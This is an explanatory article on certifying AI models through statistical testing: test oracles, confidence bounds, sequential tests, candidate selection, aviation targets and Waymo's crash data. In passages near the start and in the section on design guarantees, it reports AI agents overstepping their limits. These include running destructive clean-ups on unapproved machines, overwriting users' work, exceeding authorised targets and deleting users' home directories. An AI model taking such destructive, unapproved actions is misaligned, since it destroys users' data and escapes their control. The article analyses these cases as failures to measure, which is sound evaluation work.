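# Certifying trained AI models by testing: can high confidence be had without formal proof?

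## What does it mean to train a model for a property and certify it by testing?

To certify an AI model by testing, a developer trains it towards some desired behaviour, runs the finished model on new inputs, counts how often it misbehaves, and states how far the count justifies trusting the model. Certification is much older than machine learning. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definition from industries such as aviation, in which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements.

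In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can check each one against the requirements. A learned model gets its rules from training data, so the reviewer has no written rules to check. Tambon and colleagues concluded in 2021 that no certification method in the full sense existed yet for such systems. Developers still make claims about their models, though, and a certificate in the broad sense is a stated claim about a model together with the evidence and assumptions that support it.

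### The four steps

Suppose a language model works as an office assistant. It can read, write and delete files on an employee's computer, but it must never delete a file without the user's confirmation. To train the model for that property and then certify it (optimise-then-test), a developer states the property, trains the model to satisfy it, freezes the model and tests whether it has the property.

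Stating the property means wording it so that every run either satisfies or violates it. This takes care, because an assistant can destroy a file by overwriting it, without issuing a delete command. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model, gives "clean the folder" as an innocent instruction that can hide a command that wipes data. The wording must also specify what the user has confirmed. In one episode from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a user approved the deletion of three virtual machines, but the model could not find them under those names and ran a destructive clean-up on three others. A usable wording might be "whenever a run leaves a file's earlier contents unrecoverable, the user has already approved the loss of that particular file."

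Training a model for a property means rewarding behaviour that satisfies it. When training GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI simulated a user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

Then the developer freezes the model and everything around it that affects its behaviour, including standing instructions, tools and permission settings, because a certificate applies to only one version. OpenAI added cautionary prompts to its Codex program alongside the training, so a test without those prompts would test a different system. Implementing a model in a product can also degrade it, for example by reducing arithmetic precision. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, therefore requires evidence that results obtained on the model still hold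 after implementation.

The last step is to test the model on inputs that were not in its training data. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, requires test data disjoint from the learning data and evidence for every defined operating scenario. For the office assistant, an input is a whole situation: the request, the files on the disk, the permissions, and whatever the user does partway through. The input distribution describes which situations occur and how often. It could be the tasks that one firm's employees gave the assistant over three months, each equally likely. A failure is a run in which the contents of at least one file are lost without approval.

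An assistant can avoid deleting files by never touching them, so a developer has to measure usefulness as well as safety. OpenAI does this in its test of whether GPT-5.6 overwrites users' data. One score measures only whether the model avoids overwriting data, and a second also requires it to finish the task.

### Why the training does not settle it

A developer who has rewarded an assistant a million times for asking first knows what the rewards were, but this doesn't establish whether the finished assistant will ask first on a request that never came up in training.

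Delseny and colleagues list three errors that any learning process can leave behind. They define these errors for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but the definitions carry over easily enough to other kinds of training. Approximation error occurs when the kind of model chosen cannot represent the target behaviour exactly. Estimation error occurs because the training data are only a sample of possible inputs, so the best fit to the sample may differ from the best fit overall. Optimisation error occurs when the training algorithm stops at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. An assistant can therefore fall short of the property even when the developer rewarded exactly the right behaviour.

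Developers often reward something slightly different from what they intended. Tambon and colleagues take this lesson from a road-vehicle safety standard: an algorithm can work "as it was trained to but not as we intended to". If the assistant were trained in a similar way to GPT-5.3-Codex, the rules "leave alone whatever the user has just edited" and "ask before destroying anything" could earn identical rewards with the simulated user. An assistant that had learned the first rule would still delete an archive that nobody had opened since 2019.

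The GPT-5.6 results show that knowing a model was trained to avoid overwriting work it should keep is not enough to predict how reliably it will do so. OpenAI had used extra cautionary prompts to prevent overwrites by earlier models, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid them. In a test that adversarially injects user changes into the workspace, OpenAI reports avoidance scores of 0.83 for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and 0.73 for Luna, the cheapest, compared with 0.88 for the older GPT-5.5. If those scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something it should have kept in about one run in six. OpenAI calls this strong performance, which may be fair because the test is deliberately adversarial.

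A test with no failures on a frozen model is equally strong evidence whether the training was well designed or merely lucky, provided that the test inputs did not influence the training.

### What decides that a run has failed

Someone or something has to label each run a pass or a fail, and software engineers call that judge the test oracle. Mughal and Bilal's *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into an input, the program under test, its output and the oracle, and notes that the first three are usually easy to set up. The difficulty of finding a reliable oracle is called the oracle problem. It is acute in machine learning because many desired properties are hard to specify formally and judging them often takes specialist knowledge (*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, 2021).

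The office assistant is a fairly easy case. A short program can compare the disk before and after a run and list every file whose contents are gone. It is harder to decide whether "yes, tidy that up" counted as approval to erase a particular spreadsheet, and the developer will probably leave that to a person or another language model.

Mughal and Bilal propose a good question to ask of any such arrangement: what would one point to in defending the verdict? Their review covers language models that test ordinary software, but the question applies here too. One can defend a judge model's verdict by citing the written definition of approval if the model applied it, but if the model used its own general sense of approval, one can cite only its training, even if the verdict is the same. "We used a model as judge" therefore describes how the verdict was reached but doesn't explain why anyone should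 trust it. Just over half of the studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed reach verdicts with no specification at all.

*A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) explains that oracles can miss real failures and can also flag clean runs. Both errors directly affect the certificate. If the oracle misses half of all real violations, a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failures it catches is only a bound of 1 in 500 on all failures. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If the assistant really fails once in 100,000 runs, an oracle that wrongly flags one clean run in 10,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every true one. OpenAI similarly warns that its own automatic labels may lack precision for rare behaviours.

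### Three claims that sound alike

After the test, the developer might say any of the following about the office assistant:

1. No failure was seen.
2. The failure rate is below *p*, with confidence *c*.
3. No permitted input causes a failure.

The first type of claim covers only the runs that took place and commits the developer to nothing about the next one. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, contains such a claim. In an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, Astra did so in 0% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards did so in 48%. How much the 0% supports about future behaviour depends on the number of runs, because thirty clean runs and thirty thousand produce the same percentage.

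The second claim is a statistical certificate. It covers future runs whose inputs come from the distribution the developer sampled. It allows for failures but puts an upper bound on how often they occur.

The third is a universal claim. It involves no distribution or rate, and one bad input refutes it, however rare or contrived. "Never delete a file without confirmation" is, read literally, a universal claim. Passing tests can establish such a claim only if they cover every permitted input or a further argument covers the rest. Delseny and colleagues write that for problems with very many input dimensions, testing covers only an "infinitesimal part" of what could arise. Developers who need the universal claim usually turn to formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets a precise specification.

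Companies also publish comparative claims, which belong to none of these types. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra says that in realistic workplace tests, Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that cause data loss. This helps someone choose between the two models, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how likely either is to take such actions.

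### Why the statistical claim has two numbers

The failure rate is the probability that the assistant violates the property on an input from the stated distribution. It includes any randomness in the assistant's own behaviour, since the same request can lead to different actions on different days. Nobody observes this rate directly, so the testing procedure computes an upper bound on it from the test results. The confidence level describes the procedure rather than the assistant, and measures how often the bound is true over repeated use. If $r$ is the real failure rate and $U$ is the upper bound, confidence $c$ means that $\Pr(U \ge r) \ge c$, whatever $r$ is.

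Suppose the assistant gets through 500 independent test tasks without a failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would manage that with probability $0.99^{500}$, about 0.7%, and a worse assistant would manage it less often still. So a tester whose rule is "after 500 clean runs, declare the rate below 1%" will wrongly certify a bad assistant at most 0.7% of the time, and can claim about 99.3% confidence. Now let the tester get ambitious and declare the rate below 0.1% on the same evidence. An assistant that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 61% chance of a clean run of 500, so the confidence in this stronger claim is only 39%. The evidence has not changed. A tighter bound costs confidence, and a certificate that gives one number without the other leaves out half of what the reader needs. (How many tests a chosen pair of numbers requires is a calculation of its own.)

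The probability that a particular assistant fails less than 1% of the time depends partly on what one believed before the test, so 99.3% confidence does not mean a 99.3% chance that this assistant is good enough. If a tester only ever receives assistants with a 2% failure rate, very few will pass, but every pass will be an error. Calculating the probability for a particular assistant takes a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an explicit prior belief.

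A failure rate known with high confidence can still be too high. At a rate of 0.1%, a firm that gives the assistant 10,000 tasks a day would have about ten unapproved deletions daily. For comparison, Delseny and colleagues cite the requirement that a large transport aircraft lose a function such as flight control no more than once in a billion hours.

A failure rate is meaningful only for a given distribution of tasks. If 2% of office tasks involve removing files and the assistant mishandles 5% of those, it fails on 0.1% of all tasks. Both rates are correct for their own set of tasks. OpenAI publishes both kinds of figure for GPT-5.6. The overwrite scores come from situations built to provoke the failure. OpenAI also forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would violate the harassment policy. That forecast comes from replaying a uniform sample of past ChatGPT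 conversations, limited to text and to users who allow such use of their data. It is much closer to what a statistical certificate needs, but it is still an estimate, whereas a certificate would give an upper bound with a stated confidence.

### Guarantees by design

Testing establishes a property after training, but the choice of method can guarantee some properties beforehand. Delseny and colleagues say certification standards should leave the model type and training technique open and focus on properties that the model "must possess after training". They also describe a "backward analysis", which starts with a technique that already has some good property and then asks which problems it suits. Their example is the decision tree, a model that reaches each answer through a series of explicit decisions. Anyone can explain a tree's output by listing the decisions that led to it. This is true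 whatever data the tree learned from, so no test is needed to show it.

A developer can guarantee that an assistant asks before deleting by placing a gate outside the neural network that blocks every delete command until the user has clicked a confirmation box. No choice of network can guarantee this by itself. With the gate, the property holds whatever the network computes, provided that the gate works and covers every way a file's contents can be lost. The gate is ordinary software, which a reviewer can read. Delseny and colleagues call for an independent safeguard of this general kind whenever the model's own uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk.

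OpenAI's coding agent has something similar. By default it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment designed to restrict file edits to the current workspace, but users can switch this off. In July 2026 some users who had switched it off lost their files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the deletions most commonly occurred in full-access mode without sandboxing, when the model tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory and deleted the directory by mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported that the investor Matt Shumer lost "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI counted only "a handful" of cases and called them extremely rare. That may well be right, but the claim that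 a model never deletes files by mistake can be false even when its failure rate is very low, and with the sandbox off these users were relying on that rate.

Gates cannot enforce every property. They work for deletion because ordinary code can recognise a file being removed. There is no similar event to detect when an assistant's summary of a contract becomes misleading, so the developer has to rely on what the model learned and on tests of it. According to Delseny and colleagues, if the final verification is weak, intermediate steps such as the checks on data and training need more effort. The developer may relax some of these steps if a formal proof at the end of development fully demonstrates that the requirements are met.

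## How much confidence can a finite number of tests give?

Suppose the office assistant passes all $n$ independent tests. If its real failure rate were $r$, the probability of this result would be $(1-r)^n$. The smaller that probability is, the more confidence the tests justify that the real failure rate is below $r$.

### The bound after a clean run

A tester who wants confidence $1-\delta$ looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have probability exactly $\delta$:

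$$(1-r)^n=\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = 1-\delta^{1/n}$$

Any assistant with a failure rate above $1-\delta^{1/n}$ passes all $n$ tests with probability less than $\delta$. So a tester who certifies that the rate is at most this bound whenever all $n$ tests are clean will wrongly certify a worse assistant less than $\delta$ of the time. When $n$ is large, the bound is very close to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, which gives the "rule of three" that after $n$ clean tests, the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

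With 3,000 passes, the exact bound is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in 1 million requires about 3 million passes. The table gives the number of passes needed for several choices.

| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
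| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many tests, but making the bound on the failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The formula doesn't include the size of the model or the number of possible inputs, so 3,000 tests without a failure give the same bound for a thermostat as for a language model, provided that the assumptions hold for both.

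If people use an assistant a billion times, even a failure rate of one in a million would produce about a thousand failures. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures is at most one, the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure. The same ratio of about three tests per future use applies at any scale.

### When some tests fail

Good assistants sometimes fail tests too. One that really fails once in 10,000 tasks has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. The tester then needs a bound that allows for failures, and the standard one is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For $k$ failures in $n$ tests, its upper limit $U$ is the solution of

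$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^{i}(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability that an assistant with failure rate $U$ would fail $k$ times or fewer. With $k=0$ the sum has one term, $(1-U)^n$, and the formula reduces to the zero-failure bound. A tester who also wants a lower limit replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/2$ in the formula above and sets the lower limit to the rate at which $k$ or more failures would have probability $\delta/2$.

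At 95% confidence, one failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.16%. Two failures raise it to 0.21% and five to 0.35%. A developer who planned in advance to allow one failure could still certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, but would need about 4,740 tests.

Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself, which guarantees at least the stated confidence. Approximations can be inaccurate at the low failure rates that matter here. The usual textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, has zero width when there are no failures, wrongly implying that 3,000 passes prove a failure rate of zero. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2017) avoided that problem in *How to Learn a Model Checker* by using Wilson's interval, which is more reliable for rates near 0 and 1 but is still an approximation. After 3,000 tests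 with no failures, a one-sided Wilson limit at a nominal 95% would be 0.090%, but an assistant with a failure rate just above that has a 6.7% chance of passing all 3,000, so the real confidence is only about 93%.

The formulas also assume that the tester fixed the number of tests beforehand. A developer might plan 2,995 tests, see one failure, and continue to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more. If the assistant's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, plus a 2.6% chance of failing one of them and then passing all 1,745 extra tests. Its total chance of being certified is therefore 7.6%, when it was supposed to be 5%, and each further extension would increase it.

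### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A tester can look at the results after every test if the stopping rule allows for it. Abraham Wald devised the best-known rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It works like this:

1. Choose a failure rate $p_0$ that would be unacceptable and a lower rate $p_1$ that would be clearly fine.
2. Choose $\alpha$, the tolerated chance of certifying a model whose rate is $p_0$ or worse, and $\beta$, the tolerated chance of rejecting one whose rate is $p_1$ or better.
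3. After $m$ tests with $k$ failures, calculate how much better $p_1$ explains the results than $p_0$ does:

$$\Lambda_m=\frac{p_1^{k}(1-p_1)^{m-k}}{p_0^{k}(1-p_0)^{m-k}}$$

4. Certify the model if $\Lambda_m \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$, reject it if $\Lambda_m \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, and otherwise run another test.

Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) applied this rule to trained neural networks in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*. Each network took the current state of a physical system, such as a cruise controller or a quadcopter, and predicted whether the system could reach an unsafe state within a time limit. The dangerous error was a false negative, a prediction that the system could not reach an unsafe state when it could. The researchers considered it infeasible to train a network with guaranteed accuracy on unseen data, so they certified the networks after training.

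They wanted a false-negative rate of at most 0.2%, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points on either side, so $p_1$ was 0.1% and $p_0$ was 0.3%. They set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1%, so a network passes when $\Lambda_m$ reaches 99. Each sample without a false negative multiplies the ratio by about 1.002, and each false negative divides it by about 3. A network with no false negatives therefore passes after 2,293 samples, and each false negative adds roughly 550 to that number. The published sample counts include 2,300, 2,900, 3,400 and 4,000, as expected for zero, one, two and three false negatives if the researchers checked the ratio every hundred samples.

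The rule can need far fewer samples when a model is clearly good or clearly bad. It rejected one classifier, which copied the answer of the nearest training example, after 300 samples. Only 3 of the 48 tests needed more than 10,000. Of the six kinds of classifier, only the deep networks with sigmoid activation functions met both the false-negative target and a 99.7% accuracy target on all four systems.

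These certificates guarantee less than "at most 0.2%" suggests. The 1% risk of wrongly certifying a network applies to false-negative rates of 0.3% or more. By Wald's approximation, a network with a rate just above 0.2% would pass roughly one time in three. The rate is also a share of all samples, and the researchers balanced the samples so that half were unsafe states. A rate of 0.2% therefore means that the network misses 0.4% of the unsafe states.

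### What the calculation assumes

All these bounds assume that the model stays fixed, the tests are independent draws from the stated distribution, and the oracle labels every run correctly.

If the developer retrains the assistant or rewrites its instructions, the count of tests starts again from zero, unless there is some argument that the change couldn't have made the assistant worse. Testing many candidate models and certifying the best one also invalidates the confidence calculation, because that model may have scored best by luck.

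Tests can easily lose their independence without the developer noticing. A developer might write 100 office tasks, have a language model paraphrase each in 30 ways, and report 3,000 tests without a failure. If the assistant always handles the paraphrases of a task alike, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the 95% bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. In practice the paraphrasing probably affects the results a little, so the correct bound lies between the two. The safest remedy is to draw whole tasks at random and count each task once. The draws must also come from the right distribution, since even a perfect sample of last year's tasks may be a poor guide to performance on next year's.

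The effect of a faulty oracle depends on what kind of failures it misses. If it misses 10% of failures at random, an assistant with failure rate $r$ produces a detected failure with probability only $0.9r$. The chance of a run with nothing detected is $(1-0.9r)^n$, and the bound becomes

$$r \le \frac{1-\delta^{1/n}}{0.9}$$

After 3,000 apparently clean tests, the bound is 0.111% instead of 0.0998%. The developer can make up the difference by running about 11% more tests, which isn't much extra work.

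But the developer needs to know the 10% figure, and usually has to estimate it from another test. Suppose someone plants 50 known violations in the assistant's logs and the oracle misses 5. The upper 95% limit on its miss rate is then just under 20%, so the cautious bound on the assistant's failure rate is about 0.125%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence in the combined claim falls to 90%.

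The problem is much worse if the oracle misses a whole kind of failure. A program that compares the local disk before and after each run will catch every lost local file, but none of the files that the assistant deletes from a shared cloud folder. Three million clean runs would then put no bound on the rate of cloud deletions. A 10% miss rate measured on planted local deletions wouldn't reveal this gap, because the oracle can detect that kind of failure. So it's important to plant failures thought up by someone other than the oracle's designer.

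False alarms mostly add work. At a rate of one per 10,000 clean runs, a test of 3 million runs will produce about 300 false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some industries require failure rates far lower than any in the table. Demonstrating aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 340 years. If they ran for only one year without failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 340 times aviation's limit.

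Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot feasibly show that life-critical software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails in one hour out of a thousand, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together in only one hour out of a billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so independence can't be assumed, and checking that joint failures are that rare takes as much testing as checking a single program would.

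Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean test implies about the future. They used a Bayesian analysis. If the tester starts with no preference for low failure rates over high ones and then sees $t_0$ failure-free hours, the probability of $t$ more failure-free hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. Raising that chance to 99% would take 99,000 failure-free hours. A tester who starts with a strong belief that the software is reliable will get a higher probability, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief, which needs support from something other than the test.

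I think the argument is sound for a tester who counts only passes and failures. It doesn't rule out large tests of AI models against less demanding targets. A developer can run many copies of a language model at once, so 3 million office tasks may be feasible where 3 billion flight hours are not. Running a simulator faster than real time also helps, although the developer must then show that the simulator is realistic. Methods that use information from near misses can in principle do better than counting, but they require more assumptions.

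### A 2026 proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to certify AI systems statistically at the levels aviation uses. They argue that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to control risk but don't say numerically how much risk is acceptable. A public authority would first choose the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate the system's failure probability and put an upper bound on it. The system would pass if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

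RoMA starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian. It makes many randomly altered copies, for instance with added glare, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each one. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. From the fitted curve it calculates the probability that a random alteration would raise the network's confidence in a wrong answer above a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the probabilities, and adds a margin for sampling error.

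Because RoMA fits a curve to the scores, it can report a tiny failure probability even when no test fails. If a thousand copies produce no failures, counting failures bounds the rate at only 0.3%, but a normal curve fitted to their scores can give one in a billion. That estimate depends on the curve being accurate at about six standard deviations from the mean, and a thousand normally distributed scores rarely go beyond four. The normality check provides little evidence about the curve's accuracy where there are no data.

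Levy and Perl cite a comparison of RoMA with exact calculations on the small networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is good evidence that RoMA estimates ordinary failure rates well, but much weaker evidence about rates near one in a billion, because an error of one percentage point would be ten million times the rate itself.

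The method is harder to apply to language models. When researchers tested the effect of random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check even after the transformation. RoMA's robustness estimates were still close to the true values. One was 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, and another was 93.94% against 93.84%, which is slightly too optimistic. Levy and Perl accept that such results can't support a formal certificate. They suggest choosing a similar set of alterations for which the scores are normally distributed, such as replacing words with synonyms, but the resulting certificate would not cover typing errors.

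The margin for sampling error is a bigger obstacle at aviation's level. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For the average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true mean exceeds the observed average by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. A margin of $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence therefore requires

$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\times(10^{-9})^2}\approx 2.3\times10^{18}$$

At a million images per second, with only one calculation per image, this would take about 73,000 years. Simply counting failures would give the same bound after 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Levy and Perl note that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the sample size for their own target.

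The worked example is a camera system for automatic emergency braking, with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. The proposal describes the procedure but includes no measurements. The procedure would also need a way to convert a probability per altered image into a rate per hour. It would need another check for pedestrians that the network misses in the original image, because gRoMA analyses only images that the network classified correctly. As it stands, the proposal is most useful for its division of labour, in which the authority has to publish a limit before the test so that anyone can repeat the test after an update and see whether the system still passes. This arrangement would work just as well with the zero-failure bound and a less strict limit.

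### What driverless mileage now supports

Driverless cars are the largest public test of whether a learned system can avoid a rare and serious failure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show, at 95% confidence, that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

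Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the RAND figure, but at least one person died in a crash involving a Waymo car during those miles. According to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and was killed by an oncoming car. Waymo may well have done nothing wrong, but the RAND calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. The federal crash reports behind the article cover only June 2025 to May 2026, so they leave out any earlier deaths. Even if this was the only fatal crash in the 271.3 million miles, the upper 95% confidence limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles. Getting that limit below the national rate of 1.09 would take about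 435 million miles in total, with no further deaths. The comparison would still be rough, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths, because it says it has not yet driven far enough.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because human drivers cause injuries far more often than deaths.

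| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The injury rate corresponds to roughly 180 crashes, and its 95% upper limit is below 0.8 per million miles. The serious-injury figures imply three crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. This puts the upper limit on the serious-injury crash rate at about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human benchmark. Crash severity is judged partly from police reports, and Waymo marks it as unknown if it can't get the report in time. But even ten more serious crashes would leave the upper limit at about 0.08, so missing reports are unlikely to overturn the result.

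The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo's chart shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, because there were none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have averaged about 1.9 over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. The zero-failure bound for Atlanta is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22.

Independent research supports the general finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates per million miles as 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction varied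 from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and that Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, although the sample there was small. The study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the driverless vehicles studied.

More miles won't settle whether it is fair to compare Waymo's cars with the average human-driven fleet. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that this fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the difference in accidents may come from automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study, still under peer review, that found 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The study answers the objection about old cars fairly well, but not the one about distracted drivers.

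The 271.3 million miles were also driven by many different versions of Waymo's software. Waymo pools the data, arguing that splitting it would leave too little for firm conclusions about each version. Pooling makes sense for measuring the effect Waymo's cars have had so far, and safety researchers do the same when studying emergency braking across several manufacturers. But it can hide a bad update. If the newest version had driven 10 million of those miles with twice the usual injury rate, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.69.

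Suppose instead that a tester counted only a new version's own first 10 million miles. At the usual rate, it would have about seven injury crashes. That gives an upper limit of 1.3 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 3.77, so the tester could confirm the injury claim for each version fairly quickly. Ten million miles with no serious-injury crash would give a limit of 0.30, which is above the benchmark of 0.21. Getting below that benchmark would take about 14 million miles without such a crash. For deaths, each version would need its own 275 million miles without a fatal crash, and Waymo would probably have replaced it long before then. Waymo decides whether to release each version through a separate safety review, which combines several kinds of evidence, and uses the mileage afterwards to check that the review process has been working.

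## What changes when the tests also guide the training?

The bounds for a clean run hold when the developer chose the model before seeing any test results. Developers usually train several versions and keep the one that scores best, or study the failures and train again. Either way, the test results help decide which model gets the certificate, so the same clean run supports a weaker claim.

### Picking the best of many candidates

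Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of the office assistant, each of which fails on exactly 0.1% of tasks, and runs 3,000 tests on each version. The probability that any one version passes them all is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, so about 50 of the 1,000 will pass every test. The developer picks one of the 50 and claims with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. This claim is false for all 50. If the developer used separate tests for each version, repeating this process would lead to a false claim almost every time, whereas a 95% confidence level should limit false claims to at most 5% of the time.

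To find the right number of tests, let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate to rule out, $\delta$ the tolerated chance of a false certificate, and $k$ the number of candidates. A candidate with a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ or more passes $n$ tests with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The chance that at least one such candidate passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most $k(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, it is enough to have

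$$k\,e^{-\varepsilon n}\le\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For 1,000 candidates, a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this gives about 9,900 tests without a failure.

| Candidates | Clean tests each candidate needs (0.1% limit, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 5,296 |
| 100 | 7,598 |
| 1,000 | 9,899 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,803 |

The number of tests needed grows slowly because a bad model's chance of passing them all shrinks exponentially with each extra test. Even after selection among 1,000 candidates, the original 3,000 tests support a bound of 0.33% on the failure rate. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about 1 chance in 12 trillion of passing 3,000 tests, and 1,000 attempts raise that to at most about 1 in 12 billion.

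The derivation doesn't assume that the candidates are independent of one another, so the developer can run them all on the same 9,900 tests, certify any that pass, and choose among those for any reason. But with 1,000 candidates, that takes 9.9 million runs. The developer needs far fewer runs to pick a winner with the original 3,000 tests and then run that model alone on 2,995 fresh ones. If the developer also wants four runners-up to fall back on, $k$ is 5 and the fresh set needs 4,603 tests.

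$k$ has to include every version that the developer would have certified if it had passed. Versions dropped for other reasons, such as a poor usefulness score on separate tasks, don't count. A certificate that mentions only the certified version leaves out $k$, which the reader needs.

### When each result shapes the next training run

This correction requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the test results, but developers often build the next candidate in response to the last test. Suppose an assistant fails 3 of 3,000 tests, and the developer adds those three tasks to the training data. The retrained assistant passes all 3,000. It may have learned a general lesson, or it may have learned only those three tasks and still fail on 0.1% of everything else. The second test result would be the same in either case.

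Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly test results can become misleading when they also guide training. They generated data in which each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could really do better than 50% accuracy. They put 10,000 examples in a training set and 10,000 in a holdout set, which is data kept aside for checking. Their simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the best 500 into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the holdout. Accuracy was over 63% on both sets but stayed at about 50% on fresh data. The analyst had used the holdout at only two stages, to select attributes and to measure accuracy, and many people would consider the first use a careful check.

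Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. When the analyst asks how well a model does, the program works as follows:

1. It calculates the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout.
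3. If they differ by more, the model has overfitted. The program returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
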